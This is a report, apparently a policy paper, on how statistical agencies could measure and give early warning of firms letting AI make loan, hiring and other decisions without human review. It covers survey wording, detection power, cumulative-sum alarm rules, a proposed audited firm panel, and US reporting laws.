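| 2. Kind | Not asked | Approving or refusing | Approving or refusing | Approving or refusing |
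| 3. Share | Not asked | Not asked | 50% to 99% | All |
| 4. Changes | Not asked | 10 or more | 2 to 9 | 1 or none |
| 5. Taking it back | Not asked | Yes, all | Yes, all | No |

The answers to question 4 are assumptions. In the last two stages, people might still change a few decisions after applicants complain. The four stages would differ even without question 4, because question 1 separates the first two from each other and from the last two, and questions 3 and 5 separate the last two from each other.

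The module works less well when officers sign files without reading them. Their firm would probably answer that a person reviewed each decision, because the procedures manual requires it. A move from the top bracket of question 4 to the bottom would be a reason to investigate further, for example by planting flawed files.

The lender also has to choose which business function to report its loan decisions under. It could reasonably mark "provision of services", because loans are what it sells, "finance and accounting", because they involve money, or both. Analysts should therefore count each firm once, whichever functions it marks, before breaking the results down by function.

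### Would the respondent know?

The person who fills in the survey is often not directly involved in the decisions it asks about. The MOPS participants included finance chiefs, plant controllers and financial analysts. A finance chief at the lender would probably know that the model decides on loans under $10,000, but not how often officers overrule it on larger ones.

Surveys can reach senior respondents. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) uses a quarterly survey of German firms by the research institute ZEW, with 1,435 firms in its mid-2026 round. In another round, only 7% of respondents had no management role. In the mid-2026 round, 67.3% of respondents used AI at least several times a week, but that doesn't mean they know who checks AI's decisions elsewhere in the firm.

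MOPS participants said they would consult colleagues when necessary, and an online form could make this easier. After the grid, the respondent could enter the email address of the person who runs each function, and the Bureau could send that person the module. Some of these people would never reply, so the Bureau should keep the first respondent's answer to question 1 as a fallback.

The share of "don't know" answers is also worth publishing. If many firms that use AI in recruitment can't say whether anyone reviews its rejections, that is useful to know even without an estimate of delegation. Recording these answers as "no", as Statistik Austria does with some blanks, would hide the problem.

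The Bureau could estimate how much respondents get wrong by surveying both the head office and an employee who handles the decisions at each of a few hundred firms. If head offices reported that people reviewed each decision and a third of the employees disagreed, analysts would know roughly how far to distrust the national figure. Both answers could still be wrong, though for different reasons.

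### Would firms admit it?

A firm may not want to report that AI refuses customers without human review. In the MOPS tests, some respondents recognised that certain answers, such as promoting people because of family connections, looked bad. But when the Bureau ran the survey, some plants still chose the less flattering answers. In the OECD survey, nearly two thirds of the managers who used the tools reported at least one concern about them.

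Neutral wording can make it easier for firms to answer candidly. Buffington and colleagues describe how the Bureau replaced "balanced focus" with "combination" in a question about long-term and short-term targets, because balance sounded like the right answer. The module should avoid phrases such as "human oversight", which few firms would want to say they lack. The first answer to question 1 describes when review happens without suggesting that the firm has done anything wrong.

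Confidentiality matters more for this subject than for most. The U.S. Census Bureau may use BTOS answers only to produce statistics, and may not release them in a form that identifies a business. A lender could therefore report unreviewed decisions to the Bureau without informing its regulator. The module should explain this protection next to question 1, since respondents who don't know about it, or don't believe in it, will be as guarded as they would be without it.

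The Bureau could also use a list experiment to estimate how much firms hide. It would show a random half of AI-using firms four harmless statements about AI. The other half would see the same four plus a fifth, that AI made decisions nobody reviewed first. Each firm would report only how many of the statements were true, so it would usually not have to admit to any particular one. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of firms for which the fifth statement is true.

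This method is imprecise. If 18% of the supplement's 117,000 respondents used AI, each half would contain about 10,500 firms. Assuming the counts have a standard deviation of about one, the margin of error at 90% confidence would be around 2.3 percentage points. The experiment could show that a reported rate of 10% was really 20%, but it couldn't detect a small increase from one year to the next.

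The amount of concealment is unlikely to stay constant. If it did, it would distort the level more than the trend. After a scandal or a new law, firms might start hiding unreviewed decisions just as these became more common, and the published rate could fall while delegation rose. Repeating the list experiment in each round would help to catch a large change in concealment.

### Would it take too long?

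With skip rules, most firms would not see the module. About 18% of firms had used AI in the past two weeks, and slightly more would see the module because the grid covers six months. Most of these firms use AI in three or fewer functions, so they would answer question 1 at most three times.

If each AI user spent one minute on question 1, and a third of them spent two more minutes on the rest, the module would take an average of 0.18 × (1 + 2/3) = 0.3 minutes, or 18 seconds, across all respondents. That would add about 1.5% to the 20 minutes that the Bureau estimates the form with the AI supplement takes. For 117,000 respondents, the added time would total roughly 585 hours, compared with the 37,500 hours that the Bureau expected the 2021 MOPS to take.

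A large company that uses AI in all 15 functions would have more questions to answer than the average firm. It could answer question 1 for every function but the remaining questions for at most three, chosen at random. Without that limit, the firms with the most to report would have the strongest reason to abandon the survey halfway. Analysts could weight the answers to represent the functions left out.

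If the survey skips firms that report no AI, it would miss those that don't recognise a supplier's service as AI. The Bureau could ask question 1 to a random one in 20 of the firms that report no AI, replacing "AI" with "software or an outside service". That would add almost nothing to the average response time and would show how much delegation the main module misses. Some firms that answered yes would be using simple rules rather than AI, so a follow-up would need to ask for the name of the product or supplier.

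If BTOS has no room, the Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey is an alternative. According to *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, a February 2026 notice in the Federal Register, the survey has 230,000 respondents, takes an average of an hour and 17 minutes to complete, and rotates topics on and off the form. Firms must answer by law, so it should have less non-response than BTOS. Its results take much longer to appear, so it would work better as a check on the BTOS figures than as a replacement.

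## Could today's series give a warning in time?

Even if a survey's questions are well worded, its answers have to arrive in time, which for the hypothetical lender means while the loan officers are still on the payroll. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes the order in which indicators usually move after a major new technology appears. The technology becomes more capable and cheaper, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and only then do productivity and employment change. The paper doesn't include delegation among its indicators. At the lender, delegation comes after adoption but before the job losses, so adoption figures would move too early to signal it and employment figures too late to help.

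### How long does each instrument take?

The delay depends on how often an instrument collects data and how long its publisher takes to release them.

| Instrument | How often it collects | Time until publication |
|---|---|---|
| BTOS core questions | Every two weeks | 18 days |
| OpenAI's Signals | Monthly | 26 days for September 2026 |
| BTOS AI supplement | Twice so far | 32 days in 2024, 74 days in 2026 |
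| Anthropic Economic Index | Every few months | About two months for November 2025 |
| Eurostat's enterprise survey | Yearly | About ten months |
| MOPS | Every five or six years | About 16 months for 2021 |

The core BTOS questions are by far the fastest official source. For the two weeks ending October 4, 2026, for example, firms answered between October 5 and 18, and the Census Bureau published the results on October 22 (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The Survey of Business Uncertainty is monthly, but Allen notes that as of April 2026 it had included the AI questions only once, so there was no trend to watch.

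Getting results from a question that isn't yet on the form takes much longer. OMB approved the second AI supplement on May 29, 2025, on condition that the Census Bureau submit the final questions after cognitive testing, according to the Bureau's *Non-Substantive Change Request*. Counting from approval, and so excluding drafting time, it took nearly six months for firms to first see the questions and nearly 11 months for the results to come out.

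The Bureau can move faster. In response to an executive order of September 2026, it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the BTOS questions with "Super Intelligence or SI", and firms saw the new wording from October 19, at most seven weeks after the order. So much of the usual delay comes from testing and approval rather than from changing the online form. Cutting the testing would risk producing vague questions, like those about data in MOPS.

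### What did the 2025 shutdown cost?

BTOS lost three rounds of collection to the government shutdown, or about 60,000 responses at the usual rate. The U.S. Census Bureau will not collect the missing answers later. It also published the round due on October 9 six weeks late, on November 20. If the previous round came out on the normal two-week schedule, users had no new figures for eight weeks.

Suppose BTOS had included a question about delegation, and several lenders had let a model start deciding small loans in early October. The first answers to reflect this would have come in the second half of November, and the results would have been published in early December. Two months is a tolerable delay for a change that may take years. The gap did more harm by coinciding with the rewording of the AI question, which made the size of the series break harder to measure.

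Anthropic and the Real-Time Population Survey both kept collecting data that November. Their data would at least have shown whether anything dramatic was happening, though it could not have filled the gap in BTOS.

The "Super Intelligence" wording seems to have disrupted the series less so far. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that reproduces the Census figures, gives a national rate of 24.6% in the last round that used the old term, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two.

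### Do firms foresee their own AI use?

BTOS respondents also report whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. If these expectations were reliable, they would give six months' notice of changes in adoption. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (Highfill and Samuels, US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper, July 2026) compares the share of businesses expecting to use AI with the share that reported using it six months later.

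Businesses' early forecasts of AI adoption were too high. TechInformed reports that their answers in the third quarter of 2023 implied that the share using AI would grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024) gives an adoption rate of 5.4% in February 2024 and an expected rate of about 6.6% later that year. Allen's growth figures imply that the rate had reached only about 5.7% by September.

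Adoption then briefly grew faster than businesses expected, but by late 2025 their expectations were close to the outcomes. In the fourth quarter of 2025, over 20% of businesses expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026.

Predictions of AI use were within two percentage points of actual use on average, with large differences between industries, according to *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' summary of the paper. Under the old wording, the national rate rose by only about 1.5 points every six months, so always predicting no change would have been about as accurate.

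The wording change also limits the comparison. After about April 2025, firms answering under the old wording forecast their use of AI in producing goods or services, but the Census Bureau had stopped measuring that use by the time the forecasts fell due. The first forecasts under the new wording date from November 2025 and fell due in May 2026. The recent close match is therefore based on a single quarter's forecasts.

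Highfill and Samuels interpret the improvement as businesses getting better at judging where they can use AI, though they want a longer series to confirm it. The broader question may also be easier to answer. A furniture maker may not know whether AI will help make its chairs, but it can be fairly sure that someone in the office will use a chatbot.

A close match between totals can also hide errors that cancel out. If five firms in a hundred expect to adopt AI and don't, while five others adopt it unexpectedly, the forecast total still looks perfect. The Census Bureau could check for such errors by comparing each firm's forecast with what that firm reports 24 weeks later.

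Firms in finance, the lender's sector, underestimated the growth in their AI use between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, as did firms in professional services, which makes their estimates less useful for early warning.

Highfill and Samuels also examined whether firms' reasons for adopting AI predicted how their industries later performed. They took early adopters' reasons for using AI in 2016–2018 from the 2019 Annual Business Survey and compared them with later data on each industry's output, labour and other inputs. Productivity later grew faster in industries where firms had put relatively strong emphasis on expanding their goods or services.

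Automating labour tasks was the reason for adopting AI most relevant to delegation, but it was a poor guide to what happened. In industries where firms gave this reason, labour's contribution to output growth did not fall significantly relative to other industries, though these industries did use more capital and buy fewer services. The data cover AI from before large language models, and industry averages could hide a few firms that automated a great deal. Even so, the results give little reason to treat a firm's stated plan to automate as a forecast.

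### Did expectations change first?

Expectations could still be useful if they changed direction before adoption did. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, found that expected use began to climb in August 2024, while actual use stayed on its old trend until early 2025. That would make expected use a leading indicator, six months ahead of adoption.

The date of the second turn is less certain than it looks. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted two connected straight lines to the figures for actual use. The best fit put the bend around August 25, 2024, with growth rising from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year. On that estimate, actual use turned at the same time as expectations, so expectations gave no warning. Poleg describes the result as exploratory, and a gradual acceleration has no single starting date.

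Both August dates also fall close to August 12, 2024, when the Census Bureau replaced the entire BTOS sample. It replaced the whole sample again on July 14, 2025. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart in which adoption among firms with at least 250 employees peaked at around 14% in July and then fell to 12%. By October 2026 the rate for these firms was 40.7%, but that figure comes from the broader question.

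Growth picked up again after the 2025–26 sample finished on July 26, 2026. The national rate had been rising by about 0.12 percentage points a week since November, and it rose by 0.26 points a week over the next 12 weeks.

New samples could plausibly raise the measured rate. The Census Bureau adds no businesses to a sample during the year, so each replacement brings in a year's worth of new firms at once, and Allen notes that young firms tend to be active users of AI. But this should cause a single step up, not steadily faster growth or a decline among large firms, so at least some of the three coincidences probably have other causes. An analyst who saw a turning point in August would still need to rule out the new sample as the cause before raising an alarm.

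### How large a rise could BTOS detect?

Under 1% of American firms appear to have used AI to replace more than a small number of employees' tasks. Suppose the Census Bureau measured this practice in every round of BTOS, and the share in one sector doubled from 0.7% to 1.4%. A round yields about 19,500 responses, or roughly 1,000 for an average sector, so the number of firms reporting the practice would rise from 7 to 14.

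To judge whether chance could explain the rise, an analyst divides it by its standard error, which is the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n is the number of respondents in each round, the result is

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With these numbers, z is 0.007 / 0.00456, or about 1.5. Analysts usually want a z of about 2 before they rule out chance, so they would probably dismiss a real doubling.

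Pooling six rounds before the rise and six after it increases n to 6,000, lowers the standard error to 0.00186, and raises z to about 3.8. The table also gives the chance that the measured difference would pass the usual threshold of 1.96.

| Rounds pooled on each side | Respondents on each side | z | Chance of detecting the rise | Weeks of data needed after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.5 | 34% | 2 |
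| 2 | 2,000 | 2.2 | 58% | 4 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 2.7 | 76% | 6 |
| 6 | 6,000 | 3.8 | 96% | 12 |

These calculations assume simple random sampling, in which every firm has the same chance of being among the respondents. BTOS does not meet this assumption, which weakens the result in several ways.

Weighting usually makes estimates less precise, because some firms' answers count for more than others'. For a sector where 30% of 1,000 respondents use AI, a simple random sample would give a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Goldschlag puts the actual standard errors for sectors at about one to three points. If the figure for this sector were two, its 1,000 responses would be about as precise as 525 from a simple random sample. The pooled z would fall from 3.8 to 2.7, and the single-round z from 1.5 to 1.1.

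The Census Bureau might not publish the starting figure of 0.7%. With 525 effective responses, its standard error is 52% of the estimate, just over the Bureau's limit for publication. The Bureau could publish the 1.4% figure, so users might see their first number for the sector only after the share had doubled.

Low response is a worse problem, because more data don't solve it. Suppose the share of firms following the practice stays at 1%, and 10% of all other firms respond to the survey. If the response rate among the 1% rose from 7% to 14%, perhaps because they had become prouder of their AI, the measured share would rise from 0.7% to 1.4%. Pooling would make analysts more confident in this false increase.

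Pooling also takes time, because it requires 12 weeks of data before the change and 12 after, all with the same wording. After the rewording of November 2025, the first such comparison could have come out in May 2026 at the earliest, and the wording changed again five months later. If the share doubled halfway through the second 12 weeks, the average for those weeks would include only half the rise, and z would drop from 3.8 to 2.1.

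A delay of three or four months would leave time to act at most lenders. The actual delay is much longer, because the Census Bureau has measured task replacement only in the AI supplement, and the two supplements were almost two years apart.

### An alarm rule: the cumulative sum

Comparing two blocks of data is a slow way to monitor a series with a new figure every two weeks. The cumulative sum, a standard rule in industrial quality control, updates a running total after each round and raises an alarm when the total passes a set threshold.

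In the same sector, 7 firms in 1,000 normally report the practice, and the analyst wants to know if the number doubles to 14. She chooses a reference value between the two, say 10. After each round she adds the latest count to a running total and subtracts 10. If the total falls below zero, she resets it to zero so that earlier low counts don't offset a later rise.

| Round | Firms reporting the practice | Calculation | Running total |
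|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 + 6 − 10 = −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 + 9 − 10 = −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 + 7 − 10 = −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 + 12 − 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 13 | 2 + 13 − 10 | 5 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 + 15 − 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 14 | 10 + 14 − 10 | 14 |

The alarm sounds in round 6 if it is set to go off when the total exceeds 5, and in round 7 if the threshold is 10. A single count of 12 or 13 could easily be chance, but several high counts in a row are harder to explain that way.

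A lower threshold gives earlier warnings and more false ones. The averages below assume that the counts vary only as they would in simple random samples.

| Threshold | Average wait for a false alarm | Average wait to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33 rounds (15 months) | 1.5 rounds |
| 5 | 230 rounds (9 years) | 2.2 rounds |
| 10 | About 6,700 rounds (over 250 years) | 3.4 rounds |

For one sector, waiting an extra round or so seems worthwhile because it avoids nearly all false alarms. With 20 sectors, though, a threshold of 5 would produce a false alarm in one of them about every five months. If weighting nearly doubled the variance, as in the example above, a threshold of 10 would give false alarms about as often as the table shows for 5.

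The rule can also miss a real change. If the number of firms rose from 7 to 9 and stayed there, the total would fall by an average of one point per round and usually return to zero. Lowering the reference value to 8 would catch this smaller rise but also cause more false alarms.

The right balance depends on what happens after an alarm. A false alarm wastes a week of the analyst's time if she only calls thirty lenders to ask what has changed, but it does far more harm if a regulator restricts AI lending in response. Directive use of Claude spiked in August 2025, and half of the rise had reversed by November. That spike would have justified the phone calls but not the restrictions.

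The same rule works on the published adoption figures. The adoption rate averaged 17.9% over the first six rounds under the November 2025 wording. With a reference value one point above that average and a threshold of three points, the rule would have triggered an alarm on the figure for the two weeks ending May 17, 2026, when the rate reached 20.6%. The Census Bureau would have published that figure in early June. But the alarm would have shown only that more firms were using AI.

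### Have some sectors led the rest?

Watching a few sectors closely makes sense if changes reach them first. The information sector, which includes software, publishing and telecoms, has had the highest adoption rate since the first BTOS figures (Breaux and Dinlersoz, 2023, *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services*). Anthropic notes, citing the same survey, that one in four information businesses used AI by August 2025, about ten times the rate in accommodation and food. In spring 2026 the information sector's rate was 39.7%, compared with about 14% in retail.

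A stable ranking shows who is ahead, but not that the others are following the same path. Restaurants may never use AI as much as software companies do. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), which covers the largest listed American companies, provides evidence that firms outside technology are catching up. It found that technology firms adopted AI aggressively, while adoption at other firms was slow but accelerating. Workers' use of generative AI also grew about twice as fast in manufacturing as in finance in the year to November 2025, though from a lower base.

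The timing within BTOS is less consistent. Allen found that adoption growth slowed around the second quarter of 2025 in most of the five large industries he examined. Finance was an exception, rising from about 7% to 17% in the year to September 2025 without slowing. An analyst who treated finance as the leader would have expected faster growth elsewhere, while one who watched professional services would have expected a slowdown.

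The size of a sector's lead also depends on how the question is worded. When the Census Bureau broadened the wording, the measured rate rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. The measured rate in professional services went from nearly five times manufacturing's to less than three times, even though the gap in actual use had not narrowed.

Smaller shifts are hard to separate from noise. The U.S. Census Bureau found no significant change in the information or finance sectors between December 2025 and May 2026. These leaders may have reached a plateau, or changed too little for the survey to detect. If each estimate had a standard error of two points, a sector's rate would have to move by more than five points for the change to be significant. Kent Applied found that health care's lead over the national rate narrowed from 2.9 to 1.8 points between the first and latest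 12 weeks of data. That change is just short of significant even if health care's standard error is at the low end of Goldschlag's range.

A proper test would check whether growth in the information sector predicts growth in other sectors some months later. BTOS has about two years of data with one wording and eleven months with the next wording, which is too little to tell a real lead from a coincidence.

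A sector that leads in adoption may not lead in delegation. Sectors that adopt AI early tend to employ many specialists who can check its output. A software company might use AI in ten business functions and still have an engineer review every change before release.

Suppose a hotel chain buys two AI products, one that sets room prices every hour and another that rejects job applicants. No manager reviews the prices or the rejections before they take effect. The chain belongs to a sector with one of the lowest adoption rates in BTOS, and it uses AI in only two functions. A panel that chose its sites by adoption rate would include the software company and leave out the hotel chain.

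## How could a warning panel be built?

A panel meant to detect delegation should choose firms by the decisions they make, not only by how much AI they use. In the design below, a survey team follows the same firms in five fields for several years, asks them the delegation module's questions every quarter, and compares some of their answers with records. Before the first round, the team publishes what would count as a warning. The sample sizes and thresholds are suggestions, and a trial year would probably change some of them.

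### Which decisions to follow

A field should be on the panel if its firms took up AI early, if its decisions weigh heavily on people, or both.

| Field | Decision to follow | It counts as delegated if | Main reason to include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Releasing a code change | The change goes live before a person has read it | Early use |
| Customer service | Refusing a refund or closing an account | The customer hears before an employee opens the case | Early use, many decisions |
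| Lending | Approving or declining a loan | The applicant hears before an employee opens the file | Weight |
| Insurance | Denying or reducing a claim | The claimant hears before an employee opens the claim | Weight |
| Hiring | Rejecting an applicant | The applicant is out before anyone opens the application | Both |

Software is the clearest case of early use. Israel's Employment Service matched Anthropic's usage index to its own records of jobseekers, covering 304 tasks in 76 occupations. According to Davar's *באוקטובר חל גידול של 52% במספר דורשי העבודה ממקצועות שמשלבים בינה מלאכותית* (2026), an Israeli news article, software development was the only group of occupations where automation outweighed augmentation, with automation making up 56% of use. Most code changes are easy to undo, so unreviewed releases would matter less for their direct effects than as a hint of what other firms may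 do with agents.

Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that employers already use AI agents to reject some résumés before a person reads them. She also quotes the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas, which found that insurers and consumer product makers, as well as technology companies, blamed AI for job cuts in November 2026.

A panel could use state law to judge how much a decision matters. National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) describes a Colorado law of May 2026 on automated technology in "consequential decisions". The act it replaced counted hiring and firing among these decisions. Firms in Colorado will have to work out which of their systems the new law covers, so some respondents will already know the answer when a survey asks.

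### Which firms, and for how long?

The panel needs about 250 responding firms in each field, or 1,250 in all. For hiring, which isn't an industry, half of the firms could be staffing agencies and the other half large employers of any kind.

Surveying the same firms in each round makes a change much easier to measure. Suppose 10% of lenders let AI decide loans without review. If each round surveys a new sample of 250 lenders, the standard error of the change between two rounds is √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 250), or 2.7 percentage points. If the same 250 lenders answer both times and their answers have a correlation of 0.8, the quantity under the root falls to a fifth of its size and the standard error to 1.2 points. Getting the same precision with new samples would take 1,250 lenders in each round.

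A fixed group also loses members and misses new businesses. If 4% of firms dropped out each quarter, 28% would be gone after two years, and a lender that has just dismissed its loan officers may be especially likely to leave. The team should phone every firm that drops out and ask only whether a person still reviews the decision. It should also replace a quarter of the panel each year, so that each firm stays for four years and new businesses can join.

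Being on the panel may change what firms do. A manager who has to report every quarter that nobody reads rejected applications may assign someone to read them. If firms that have just joined report more unreviewed decisions than similar firms in their third year on the panel, the questions are probably having this effect.

Alongside the panel, the team would give the same module to a random sample of 2,000 other firms in the same weeks. Some of them will be in fields nobody thought to watch, such as rental housing, where a landlord's software might turn down tenants. The sample also helps expose false alarms. If a court case makes managers everywhere more aware of automated decisions, answers should shift in both groups.

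### Checking the answers against records

A firm's own case-management software is the best data source to start with. Each quarter, panel firms would report four counts for the named decision: how many they made, how many took effect before an employee opened the file, how many a person reviewed before they took effect, and how many of those the person changed.

Asking for counts is safer than asking for percentages, because respondents may divide by different totals. Suppose a lender decides 4,000 applications, of which 3,000 take effect without an officer opening them, and officers review the other 1,000 and change 20. Officers overrode 2% of the decisions they reviewed, but a respondent who divided by all 4,000 would report 0.5%.

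Firms could also report how many employees made such a decision without AI during the quarter. This would help check their claim that current staff could take the work back. It would also partly address the complaint in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) that federal surveys of AI adoption often ask yes-or-no questions and aren't linked to worker outcomes.

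Auditors would then check a sample of decisions at about 30 firms a quarter. For a lender that claims to review everything, an auditor could pick 60 decisions at random from the full list and compare when an employee first opened each file with when the applicant got the answer. If 5% of the lender's decisions went out unreviewed, the chance that the sample would include none of them would be 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. An employee could open a file without reading it, so some audits should include planted flaws.

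Developers' logs matter most for firms that use agents, because they can record whether a person, a classifier or no one approved an action. Anthropic's survey of Claude users shows that a developer can link survey answers to usage data without publishing anyone's conversations. Anthropic also now samples some conversations every day instead of relying on single weeks of data, so a panel could match each quarter's answers to usage in the same quarter.

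Anthropic linked individuals, however, and a panel would have to link firms. A workable procedure would have four steps:

1. The firm consents and lists its accounts with every AI supplier, including those it reaches through a cloud service.
2. The survey team gives the firm a random code and sends each developer the account numbers with that code.
3. The developer returns counts for each code, such as how many actions a person approved.
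4. The survey team joins the counts to the firm's answers.

The survey team never shares answers with the developer or sees customers' conversations with the AI. The developer does learn which of its customers are on the panel, and this is one reason to ask for their consent first.

### What would independent access require?

Outsiders also need a way to check the developer's counts. At a minimum, they should be able to run their own classifier on a sample of the consenting firms' records, inside the developer's systems if necessary. The developer would have to tell them in advance about changes to default settings and to the models that label records. They would also need the right to publish without the developer's approval.

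Existing arrangements fall well short of this. The US Department of Labor has signed data-sharing agreements with companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). The acting labor secretary, Keith Sonderling, told Axios that "the government does not have the data" and that the findings would be public. Publishing the findings is useful, but it doesn't let others check the underlying records.

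The U.S. Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* lists 41 founding partners that have committed to share data and insights. They include Workday and Eightfold AI, which sell recruitment software, but not Anthropic. These suppliers may have better evidence of delegation in hiring than model developers do, because their systems can record when a recruiter opened an application and when the rejection went out. An official working on the hub told FedScoop in April 2026 that private data contain "leading indicators" of economic change, but nobody has yet shown that they contain leading indicators of delegation.

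The U.S. Senate bill *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would create a more formal channel but rule out this kind of linking. AI providers and their business customers could choose to send the Department of Labor aggregated figures on usage by task, place, age group and period, but not employer-specific performance data or anything a contract keeps confidential. The data would have to be at least 91 days old, so figures for March could not arrive before June 30. FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the bill's supporters, which suggests that developers will accept sharing on those terms.

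*Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a proposal from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, would have developers share anonymised usage data that researchers can link to employment, pay and hiring by occupation. Israel's study already does something similar with published data. Neither would show which employers had stopped reviewing decisions. The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025) looks more helpful, because it calls for advice on giving researchers better access to individual records held by the Census Bureau and other agencies. Access to developers' logs would still need a separate agreement.

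### What would count as a warning?

A field would give a signal in a given quarter if both of these conditions held:

- Compared with the same quarter a year earlier, at least 13 more of the 250 firms (5%) report that the named decision takes effect before anyone reviews it.
- Either at least 8 more firms (3%) say their present staff could not take the decision back, or the median time that reviewers spend on a file has fallen by at least a quarter.

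The panel would issue a warning if at least two of the five fields gave signals for two quarters in a row. If only one field did, the team would look into it without announcing anything.

Comparing each quarter with the same one a year earlier avoids seasonal swings, which can be large. In Anthropic's data, requests about tax were eight times as common on April 14 as on an average day in May. Waiting for two quarters guards against short-lived spikes, such as the rise in directive use of Claude in August 2025, but a sudden change would then take up to six months to trigger a warning.

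Chance alone should seldom produce a signal. If about 20 of the 250 firms changed their answer at random each year, roughly half in each direction, the probability of a net rise of 13 would be well under 1%. News stories, new laws and changes to popular software are a bigger danger, because they can shift answers in several fields at once.

The team should therefore verify a warning first. Over the next eight weeks, the team would contact every firm that had begun to report unreviewed decisions and ask to see its records. If the confirmed rise in a field still came to at least 13 firms, the team would run a wider survey of that field to measure how common the practice was. Any decision about regulation would wait for that survey.

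### An invented two-year case

All the numbers in this example are invented. For simplicity, the same 250 firms in each field answer every quarter. The table shows how many report that their named decision takes effect before review.

| Field | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 40 | 41 | 43 | 42 | 46 | 47 | 50 |
| Customer service | 50 | 52 | 51 | 55 | 58 | 60 | 61 |
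| Lending | 20 | 21 | 22 | 25 | 29 | 35 | 41 |
| Insurance | 15 | 15 | 17 | 16 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Hiring | 25 | 26 | 25 | 28 | 33 | 40 | 42 |

Customer service has the highest numbers throughout but never gives a signal, because its largest rise over a year is 10 firms. In Q5, lending is up by 9 firms on the year and hiring by 8, which is too few for a signal. In Q6, both are up by 14, and in Q7, lending is up by 19 and hiring by 17.

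The supporting measures also change. The number of lenders whose staff could not take loan decisions back rises from 6 in Q2 to 14 in Q6, and from 6 in Q3 to 16 in Q7. In hiring, the median time spent on an application falls from 90 seconds to 60 in both comparisons. The panel therefore issues a warning in October of the second year. Among the 2,000 other firms, the number reporting unreviewed decisions has risen only from 40 to 46 in a year, so there is little sign that managers in general have started answering differently.

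Since Q3, 23 lenders have begun to report unreviewed decisions and 4 have stopped. In hiring, 22 organizations have begun and 5 have stopped. The team contacts the 45 organizations that have begun and gets records from 40.

| Field | New cases | Provided records | Confirmed | Stopped | Confirmed net rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 23 | 21 | 18 | 4 | 14 |
| Hiring | 22 | 19 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

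The other ten employers that provided records had screened applicants by the same fixed rules for years, such as requiring a driving licence. They began reporting this screening after reading about a lawsuit over hiring software. Most firms in the comparison sample don't hire enough people to use such software, so the lawsuit barely affected their answers.

Only lending still passes the threshold, so only lenders go on to the wider survey in January of the third year. The records also show that 12 of the 18 confirmed lenders bought the same supplier's product. That supplier's sales therefore explain most of the rise, and the team should call the supplier next. A statistical test that treated the 18 lenders as independent would have made the trend look more certain than it was.

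Without verification, the public would have heard that AI was taking over hiring as well as lending. A year later, some of those people might have ignored a better-founded warning.

### Legal and practical limits

Taking part would be voluntary unless Congress or an existing survey law required it. If 10% of firms responded, as in BTOS, the team would have to invite 12,500 to fill the panel. Axios reports that response rates to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' surveys have fallen sharply, and Sonderling conceded that many people no longer trust the agency. Giving each firm a private report on how it compares with others in its field might persuade more to join, although firms that care about such comparisons may not be typical.

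The confidentiality rules that protect firms' answers would stop the Census Bureau from passing names to outside auditors or developers. Auditors would have to work under the Bureau's own confidentiality rules, and firms would have to consent before their answers were linked to logs. The Bureau would also have to limit the detail it published, because in a group of 250 insurers, a figure for large insurers in one state could reveal a single company's answer.

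A federal panel would need OMB's approval but could get it before the wording was final, as the second AI supplement to BTOS did. The U.S. Census Bureau finished two rounds of cognitive testing three weeks after OMB approved the supplement, and submitted the final text as a "non-substantive" change. A university using its own money would not need OMB's approval, but it would lack the Bureau's legal protections and list of businesses.

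The cost would be modest by the standards of official statistics. Four rounds a year, each covering 1,250 panel firms and 2,000 others, would require 13,000 interviews. At $100 per interview and $5,000 for each of 120 audits, the annual bill would be $1.9 million before salaries and software. These prices are guesses, and audits of large insurers could cost far more.

Developers' commercial secrecy may be the hardest limit to remove. A count of the decisions AI makes for a bank shows how much the bank buys from the developer, which competitors would like to know. Where the product allows it, firms can partly avoid this problem by exporting their own logs and giving them directly to the survey team. The developer then discloses nothing about its customers, but the team has to trust that the firm exported everything.

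### Current proposals for mandatory reporting

Several American laws and bills would make employers report how AI affects jobs. Giella describes the state laws, and Maruccia's *A new bipartisan bill* describes a federal bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act.

| Measure | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices | Whether AI contributed to a mass layoff | In force since 2025 |
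| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | AI in employment decisions, and layoffs linked to AI | In force since October |
| California SB 951 | Mass layoffs due to AI, with a quarterly state summary | Signed in September, in force from July 2027 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Yearly reports on jobs, AI tasks and human oversight | Passed in June, apparently still awaiting the governor |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Quarterly reports on layoffs and other job effects | Before Congress |
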